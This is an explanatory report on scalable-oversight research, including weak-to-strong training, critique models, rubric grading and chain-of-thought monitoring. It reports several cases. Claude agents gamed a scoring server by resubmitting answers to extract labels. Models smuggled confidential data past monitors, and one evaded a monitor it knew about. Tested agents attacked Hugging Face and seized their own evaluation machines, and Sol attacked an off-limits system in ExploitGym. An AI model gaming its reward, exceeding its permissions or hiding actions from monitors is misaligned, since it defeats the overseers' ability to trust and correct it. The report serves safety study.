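Reviewers in both OpenAI studies saw the model's opinion of the work. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether hiding that opinion works better. Their AI fact-checker was more accurate than people, which makes it hard for people to improve on its judgments. They cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

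Jain and colleagues first divided the work between the fact-checker and human raters. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. When this was 62% or lower, a majority vote of the raters decided instead, which happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 89.3%.

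They then compared nine kinds of help on the 280 difficult sentences, and only one significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help.

Adding the reasoning and verdict made people rely on them too much. When the fact-checker was right, these raters did much better than unaided ones, 86% against 71%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and overall there was no clear gain. This happened even though they had been warned in a tutorial and several times on screen that the tool could be wrong. Jain and colleagues also offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate ratings, but raters shown the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much. Raters who saw only the evidence did better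 than unaided ones when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong.

When several raters used the evidence and voted on each of the 280 sentences, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, with a little under a third fewer errors than the fact-checker made alone. The figures imply that the fact-checker alone made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them in sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. The raters did not review those sentences, which contain about three quarters of the remaining errors. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the true improvement may be somewhat smaller.

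The benefit of assistance then faded. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer significantly changed their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that the combination of people and AI is a "moving target". Professional reviewers of dam reports are more like the practised raters than the beginners, so they might gain little from an assistant designed for beginners.

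Elasky and colleagues saw a related failure in two of their model judges, which checked less themselves once a critic was added. They suggest testing in advance whether a judge will verify what a critic says, which makes sense for human reviewers too. One way to get people to verify a critic's claims is to show them the evidence and leave the verdict to them.

### Critiques of critiques

McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They did not know when a second step would be appropriate, or whether critiques could support one. Jain and colleagues list recursive reward modelling among the methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. OpenAI's earlier book-summarising project had something like several levels, since labellers judged higher-level summaries against the model's own lower-level ones, but the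 model only supplied a shorter text and did not evaluate anything.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if checking an answer is easier than producing one, then checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and so on at each further level. They hired 32 university graduates, most of whom worked full-time in data annotation. At the first level, a person read two answers to a multiple-choice question, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the second level, a person also read two first-level critiques before writing their own and choosing an answer. At the third level, a person read two critiques of critiques in addition to all of this.

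When people wrote everything, accuracy rose at each level. On school mathematics questions, it went from 66.3% for a first answer to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the first, second and third levels. Much of the gain came from the extra work, since a third-level verdict uses seven contributions instead of one. The third level beat a majority vote that took about the same total effort by only about two questions out of 64. The advantage was similar on an English test.

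The results were weaker when Qwen language models wrote the answers and critiques, which is the case that matters for oversight. On the mathematics questions, which were now harder, people working alone got 43.8% right. They got 68.8% when criticising the larger Qwen model's answers, 70.3% when judging its critiques, and 65.6% at the third level. Accuracy also fell between the second and third levels with the smaller model, on both mathematics and English. The drops were between one and three questions out of 64 and could be chance, but they don't support the idea that each further level makes the job easier. Wen and colleagues describe their findings as encouraging, which is fair for the first two levels.

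Wen and colleagues also did not use the verdicts they collected to train the next helper, so their experiment cannot show whether a helper's blind spots grow along the chain, a question Leike and colleagues left open. Cost is probably one reason no one has tried the full version. McAleese and colleagues considered training a coding model with and without critic-assisted labels, which would test only one level, and found even that too expensive.

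Some current work aims to make the first helper much stronger. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes training "oversight assistants", models that study another AI model and report to people on its behaviour. An assistant first learns from a large collection of experiments on the other model, then practises on oversight tasks with verified answers. Finally, it learns to answer questions in ordinary language, such as when the other model deliberately underperforms. Steinhardt reports training assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Like CriticGPT's planted bugs, the verified tasks provide a reliable training signal, but only for behaviour that somebody already knows how to check.

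## Can weak supervisors train stronger models?

Amplification, debate and critique models all try to improve the supervisor's judgement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead measured how much a capable model could learn from flawed judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system that outperforms them. The larger model almost always did better than its supervisor, but the gain was smallest on the task closest to how developers train chatbots. When Anthropic tried one of the best later methods on a production model, it made no significant difference.

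The team was part of OpenAI's superalignment programme, which had set a four-year deadline for working out how to control systems much smarter than people. The team reasoned that a strong model may already be able to do a task, so the labels only have to show which task people mean. Suppose a trainee engineer marks a thousand dam reports as safe or unsafe. She knows little geology, so she marks a report as safe when the only problem is weak rock. The model was trained on far more geology than she has studied. It might use that knowledge to learn to predict whether a dam will hold, or it might learn to predict what she would say. Predicting what she would say fits her labels better, because it reproduces her mistakes too. Weak-to-strong generalisation happens when the model nevertheless learns something closer to predicting whether the dam will hold.

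### Performance gap recovered

Each test uses three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune (train a little further) on correct labels. It then labels a new set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The student is a large model that they fine-tune on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, which they fine-tune on correct labels. Its score is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

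Performance gap recovered (PGR) is (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor). If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points, for a PGR of 0.67. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

The measure does not reflect the size of the gap. A supervisor at 86%, a student at 88% and a ceiling at 89% also give 0.67, although the student gained only two points. The measure also requires correct labels, so nobody can calculate it for work that nobody can check. The experimental design resembles sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-experts, and has the same limit. But it is fast and cheap because it needs no human participants and works with any pair of models.

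### What the OpenAI team found

Burns and colleagues used models with the same general design and training text as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows how much of the gap students recovered with ordinary fine-tuning and with the most successful addition to it.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | Most successful addition |
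|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% where the two models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models, which helped the largest students most |
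| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last task is reward modelling, using data from ChatGPT's training. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Their result may even overstate how well RLHF would work, because they measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether it would resist reward hacking once an agent trained on its scores.

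The confidence term rewards the student for being sure of its own prediction even when that contradicts the label. On the language tests it helped by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but when the student was small it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. In the chain for chess, a small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels examples for the next, like the chain of helpers in recursive reward modelling. Three small steps lost less performance than one large step, which is modest evidence that errors need not grow along such a chain. The same approach helped only slightly on the language tests and not at all on reward modelling.

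Students also got worse if they trained too long. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tests, stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. With unlimited examples, a student trained this way should end up copying its supervisor exactly. Surprisingly, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did.

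### Why the analogy may be too kind

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman system. Both could make the results look better than they should.

The first concerns imitation. A future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes, so they were less likely to imitate their supervisor. The larger students' resistance to copying is therefore weak evidence that future models would resist copying human supervisors.

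The second is what they call pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text contains good answers to similar questions, so the labels may only have prompted the students to reproduce what they had already learned from it. Text contains no such examples of superhuman performance. As a first check, the researchers used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise models that had learned about images without any labels, and the students did far better than AlexNet. This shows that a student need not have seen the answers. But people can recognise the objects in the pictures, so the test doesn't cover knowledge that people lack.

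Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much the effect depends on pretraining. They took 154 saved versions of one model with about seven billion parameters, and 317 of another, from successive points in pretraining, and trained each on labels from a model of about one billion parameters, which judged whether answers were helpful or harmless. Only the later versions outperformed their supervisor, and the gains then levelled off. The best predictor of success, ahead of the usual measure of pretraining progress, was how easily a simple classifier could already read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity.

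Their mathematical model offers an explanation for the levelling off. Pretraining has to place the student near the right answer, and training on weak labels then pulls it closer until its error reaches a floor. Part of that floor is 2φ²/μ², where φ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the right answer. Doubling φ quadruples this part of the error. The model is far simpler than a real language model, but together with the experiments it suggests that the leakage problem is serious. A student may do well on textbook rock mechanics, but whether it would do as well on a kind of failure that no geologist has described depends on whether pretraining formed that concept too. Nobody has tested this.

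### Replications and shared mistakes

The basic effect has held up. EleutherAI, a research group, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with eight billion, and found weak-to-strong generalisation on all 21 language datasets where there was any gap to recover. Attempts to improve on this were less successful. Neither retraining the student on its own corrected labels nor removing suspicious labels helped consistently. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models may have been too small, since Burns and colleagues saw the largest benefit with much bigger ones. EleutherAI concluded that even if a model generalises in the right direction, somebody has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

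*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap and found that a student's gains from a weak supervisor depend heavily on the two models knowing different things. In theoretical work, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that a student picks up less of its supervisor's reliance on misleading patterns in the data when the two models represent those patterns differently. If the trainee engineer and the model had learned geology from the same faulty textbook, her labels would confirm the model's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on whether its confidence matches that accuracy.

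A more worrying possibility is that a student behaves well only where its supervisor can check. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) trained students on weak labels for harmlessness, sometimes alongside a conflicting goal. Most students became more harmless than their supervisors. The paper also measured what it calls deception, meaning misbehaviour in areas that the student understands and the supervisor does not, and found that it increased as the gap between the models widened. The paper acknowledges that this may be because the supervisor's labels contain more errors in the areas that only a stronger student understands. The experiment therefore shows misbehaviour that an overseer would struggle to notice, but not that any model intended it.

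In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes critiques instead of labels, and a strong model uses them to revise its answers. This improved performance on reasoning and alignment tasks, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. The method combines weak supervision with the critique models that OpenAI studied, but OpenAI's critics were at least as capable as the models they criticised.

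### Claude agents search for better methods

In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR for a pair of small open models. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the models again had to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Each agent could write code, train models, share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each one a different, vague starting direction.

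Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the main result. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Agents that weren't given different starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored lower, though they still almost tripled the human score.

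The comparison favours the agents. The two researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones, spent far more hours on the task and could submit unlimited attempts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues admit that the unlimited attempts made the test set more like practice material, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting that test. Burns and colleagues were more careful, keeping their largest model and about half of the language tests out of development.

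The methods' results on tasks the agents had not worked on are a better guide. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on what the student could already do before training, and the student could do much less on code.

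The trial at production scale used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a method with a PGR of 0.78, so the one that reached 0.97 seems not to have been tried in production. The tested method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preferences before training, and then trains on corrected labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of doing it. One trial of one method isn't enough to tell whether the approach works at scale, but the evidence for the agents' methods so far comes from small models.

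The agents also tried to game the task, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to pick it without using the supervisor's labels.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which worked. They also grouped the programs by the model that had written them and learned which groups were more often right.
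- Some trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the luckiest and built the next round on it.
- Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and saw from the score whether it was right. They used this to extract the correct labels for the five questions they were least sure about.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Adding safeguards did not solve the problem because the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours. The agents were themselves capable systems working for a simple reward, and their supervisors had to read through their work to discover that the reward was misleading, which people could still do here. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that all the methods remained understandable, but they expect that optimising only for results will eventually produce methods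 that are hard to verify.

### Ten failures with a score

Later in 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a second Anthropic project, gave agents ten problems that could already be measured with public benchmarks. They included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model, and the results were scored on three to five benchmarks. The score is similar to the PGR, but it runs from the untrained model's result to a perfect one, and there is no weak supervisor. The researchers averaged the benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them.

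The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements largely carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to Petri, an automated audit in which AI models invent difficult situations and judge how the tested system behaves. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly by repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 was the method reported for any failure.

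The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in safety research for ideas. The best agent method beat the best human one on every failure for which people had submitted something. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

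The methods may also have damaged the models' general abilities more than the reports suggest. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but their check could miss drops of about ten points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

One experiment resembled the weak-to-strong problem. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind on a general capability index (156 against 158), a much smaller gap than those Burns and colleagues studied. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same kind of audit that measured its success, so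 the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour the audit would miss.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their ten problems from ones that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, for this distinction. The paper argues that handing safety research to AI agents could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of that research consists of vague tasks with no clear measure of success. If people can't judge the results reliably, the agents' mistakes go unnoticed and end up in an overall assessment that is convincing but wrong. A developer might then release a dangerous system in good faith. Benchmarks avoid this problem as long as they measure the right thing, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

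Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could bridge this gap. If the agents found methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents on vaguer tasks, such as deciding how to scope a research project. But they would have no correct labels for scoping, so they could not calculate how much of the performance gap the student had recovered. They would have to trust that a method that worked on chat, mathematics and code had also worked on scoping.

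## Which methods entered production training?

No developer has disclosed using debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, as proposed in 2018, to train a released model. Developers rely mostly on AI feedback, in which a model scores outputs against written principles or a rubric (a list of marking criteria), and on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. They also use models to read the reasoning that other models write out before answering, which the 2018 proposals did not include.

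Companies reveal much less about training than about testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable broadly released model, describes alignment training in one paragraph and testing at great length. Readers can learn from documents like this that a company uses a method, but seldom how much of the training depends on it.

### Constitutional AI

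Anthropic had trained an assistant on ratings from people, who rewarded it for dodging harmful requests. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without any human labels of harm. For judging harm, people supplied only a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

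In the first stage, self-revision, the researchers give a model trained only to be helpful requests meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommends an app. The researchers ask what is harmful about this answer, and the model replies that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against the idea. After several rounds of critique and rewriting, each using a principle drawn at random, they fine-tune a model on the final versions.

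In the second stage, the revised model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. The researchers combine these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplies the reward as in ordinary RLHF. AI labels therefore replace human labels only for harm.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels of harm. The comparison may slightly favour the new method, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older assistants had learned from raters who rewarded evasion.

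Bai and colleagues described their aim as scaling supervision, meaning getting more from a smaller amount of better human oversight, which is close to the 2016 meaning of scalable oversight. The AI labels mostly replaced judgements that people could have made themselves, since an ordinary person can usually tell whether an answer helps somebody break into a network. The researchers hoped the approach might also work for systems that outperform people, provided that the supervising model's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and it stays aligned with the intended goals. They found that larger models were better at recognising harm, which is some evidence for the first condition, but they did not test the second.

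Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists Constitutional AI among the model's training methods, alongside human feedback and training in selected character traits. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses. This is feasible only because models first learn what words like "harmless" mean from human writing, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of Claude's reward comes from these rankings.

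### Rules and rubrics

OpenAI preferred narrower rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued that general guidelines, such as "choose the less harmful response", leave the grading model to decide what counts as harmful. Vague instructions cause the same problem with human raters. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters preferred answers that referred users to a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped anyone in another country.

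Their method works as follows.

1. Researchers write short statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user.
2. They rank combinations of these statements. If the model should refuse a request, the best answer apologises briefly and declines without judging the user. An answer that also lectures the user ranks lower, and one that complies ranks last.
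3. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given answer.
4. During training, the total reward is R + Σ wᵢφᵢ. R is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is the probability for statement i (or for a combination of statements), and wᵢ is its weight.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write some ideal answers and some with a specified fault, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. OpenAI similarly planted bugs to train CriticGPT.

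People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to adjust the grader's instructions. But the grader had to be a large model, because on those answers the smallest version judged only 43.8% of the statements correctly, while the largest judged 93.6% correctly.

On a score that combines safety and usefulness, the rule-trained model reached 97.1, a model trained on human safety labels reached 91.7, and a model trained without safety data reached 95.8. The model trained on human labels refused too many harmless requests. The rules therefore fixed a problem that human feedback had introduced, but the gain over training without safety data was only 1.3 points.

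In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and that it planned to use them in later models. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight, and that the rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

The record for GPT-5 is less complete. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, training penalises answers that break safety policy, more heavily for serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. OpenAI does not say there what scores the answers, but it is presumably a model, because training produces far too many answers for people to read.

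OpenAI provided firmer evidence in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which reports that some of its graders had mistakenly seen models' chains of thought. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the report, these graders are language models that score transcripts, and the scores feed into the reward. The mistake affected the training of several recent models, so OpenAI used model grading in training them.

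Developers of open-weight models have described their rubrics in more detail. In its report on Kimi K2 (2025), Moonshot AI explains that, on tasks without a checkable answer, the model writes several responses and grades them itself by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics block tricks such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining how good the response is. Moonshot also trains the model's grading on tasks with checkable answers, to keep its judgement tied to something objective. It concedes that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

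Rubrics are a form of decomposition. Mu and colleagues found that models are more accurate when they answer one specific question at a time than when they apply a whole policy at once. But as in amplification, somebody has to choose the questions beforehand, so a rubric for the dam report would reveal the weak rock only if its writer had included a question about it.

Good behaviour on graded tasks may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, learned from more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated against a set of rules. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on it, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that it mostly avoided racist statements when answering factual questions, but that after the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

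### Process supervision and verifiable rewards

Process supervision rewards the individual steps of a model's reasoning, whereas principles and rubrics usually grade a finished answer. It appeals to people worried about oversight because it would train a model to reason in ways they can follow and would let them see where an argument goes wrong.

The best-known evidence for supervising a model's reasoning steps is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained two reward models on solutions to mathematics problems. One learned only from whether the final answer was right, and the other from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. For each test problem, a language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and the reward model chose one. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained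 on final answers. The researchers did not use either reward model to train the model writing the solutions, so they did not test whether the advantage would survive a model learning to exploit the reward.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tried to use process supervision for training and gave it up. Its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because people are too slow to label at scale and model labels may not be good enough. Third, a learned grader is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still thought such graders were useful for ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested. It also cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

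DeepSeek chose verifiable rewards instead. For its experimental model R1-Zero, a program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran code against tests and checked that the output followed the required format. On a competition mathematics exam, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use them in a later stage of training the released R1, to reward helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests.

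Verifiable rewards avoid the problem of scalable oversight more than they solve it. They work where checking is easy, so they provide the most reliable training signal on the tasks that least need new oversight methods. Formal mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof-checking program can confirm a proof too long for any mathematician to read, as long as somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

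A correct reward also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will carry over to new problems. In experiments on debate training, Kenton and colleagues compared the solver's rewards on its training problems with its rewards on new ones. The difference was larger when the rewards came from an answer key than when they came from an AI judge, which means the solver trained with the key had fitted its training problems more closely. That solver still had the highest accuracy on new problems.

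Process supervision has since returned with models doing the grading. A correct final answer is weak evidence that a mathematical proof is sound, so Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), used proofs scored by experts to train a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and gives it a mark. The verifier could earn reward for the right mark while inventing flaws to justify it, so the researchers added a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier's marks then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. DeepSeek used the same reward method for V3.2-Speciale, released that December. This is the closest any released model has come to recursive reward modelling, though mathematicians can still mark these proofs.

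### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can monitor this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to make tests pass without fixing the code. In the dam example, the engineer could read the system's working notes and find that it had considered a lower figure for the rock and chosen not to mention it. The early proposals do not include this method because no system in 2018 wrote its reasoning in ordinary language. Monitoring mainly detects bad behaviour, and people decide how to respond, for instance by stopping a training run or changing the training.

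According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". A model whose reward depends on its chain of thought may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Monitoring needs reasoning that nobody has rewarded, so it conflicts with process supervision, which rewards reasoning that looks right. To protect monitoring, OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought at all. The accident at OpenAI broke this policy by giving graders access to the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. OpenAI presented evidence that the breach had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

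OpenAI has quickly expanded its use of the method. It first monitored its employees' coding agents and many of its largest training runs. It now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, including in training and by customers. Inside the company, alerts go to people who can stop the work.

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". OpenAI tests this by asking a monitor questions whose answers OpenAI already knows, such as whether a hint planted in a task changed the model's answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and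 sometimes almost none. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse too.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models were told to smuggle out confidential figures while doing an ordinary task, and both succeeded. Sol hid the figures subtly, for example in image metadata, while Astra usually put them in obviously encoded comments.

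OpenAI also measured how well the models can control their chains of thought when a user asks them to, such as by alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something unrelated. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it. Astra can do far more without writing any reasoning, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

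Two findings make the evasion less worrying. Astra does not seem able to hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so it may evade monitors only on tasks it can complete without writing much down. Most of the evasion also occurred when testers asked for it, although Astra sometimes tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew about the monitor.

OpenAI does not know what caused the increase in control. It is fairly confident that Astra's training did not directly grade chains of thought to any significant degree, and it does not think the architecture is the explanation. Unlike in earlier models, control grew especially during reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were nonetheless alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which can repeat internal computation before the model writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself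 than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

Chain-of-thought monitoring was cheap and useful almost as soon as reasoning models existed, and it became part of deployed systems faster than any other method described here. But evidence from Astra suggests that it may weaken as models improve, when a method meant to scale should hold up. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it had not specified the limit when it released Astra.

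### Debate and amplification

Google DeepMind's debate training was only an experiment, and Kenton and colleagues do not claim that any released model was trained this way. But they expect the problem it addresses to become common. They think AI feedback could become the main form of training on tasks without known answers, and they call it natural for each generation of models to judge the next.

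In the same interview with Reed, Irving said the leading companies' plans for controlling very capable systems all combine character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and heavy monitoring. By scalable oversight he meant training in which models supervise themselves, so that supervision keeps pace as they improve. That description fits Constitutional AI and rubric grading at least as well as debate. Critique models have come closer to production than debate has. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it had begun work on adding similar models to its human labeling process for training data.

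Developers' silence about a method is weak evidence that they don't use it, because most of them publish little about training. A company could be using debate without saying so. The grades in the table are based on what developers have disclosed.

| Method | Theory | Experiment | Production | Beyond expert checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | None | Less harmful at equal helpfulness | Yes, in Claude | Untested |
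| Rule-based and rubric grading | None | Beat human safety labels on OpenAI's score | Yes, at OpenAI and Moonshot | Untested |
| Process supervision with human labels | None | Better at choosing correct solutions | None disclosed | Untested |
| Verifiable rewards | Correct if the check is | Large gains in mathematics and code | Yes, in DeepSeek-R1 | Formal proofs only |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | None | Catches more than watching actions alone | Yes, for detection | Untested, and weaker in Astra |
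| Debate | Guarantees for stable arguments | Mixed, with slower reward hacking in one training run | None disclosed | Untested |
| Amplification | Informal argument | Worked on puzzles | None disclosed | Untested |

Except for verifiable rewards, the methods used in production have no theory that establishes when their feedback can be trusted, so confidence in them depends on tests.

### Do current graders supervise well?

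Reward hacking tests these methods in practice, because it shows where a grader can be fooled. In his Hinton Lectures (2026), Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, he said, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. One of his main examples is from the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation.

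OpenAI's later results are better than that account suggests. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text. The testers put a second copy of the string in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says Astra's training penalised cheating on other tasks but did not include traps like this one, so what Astra learned seems to extend beyond the cases its graders saw.

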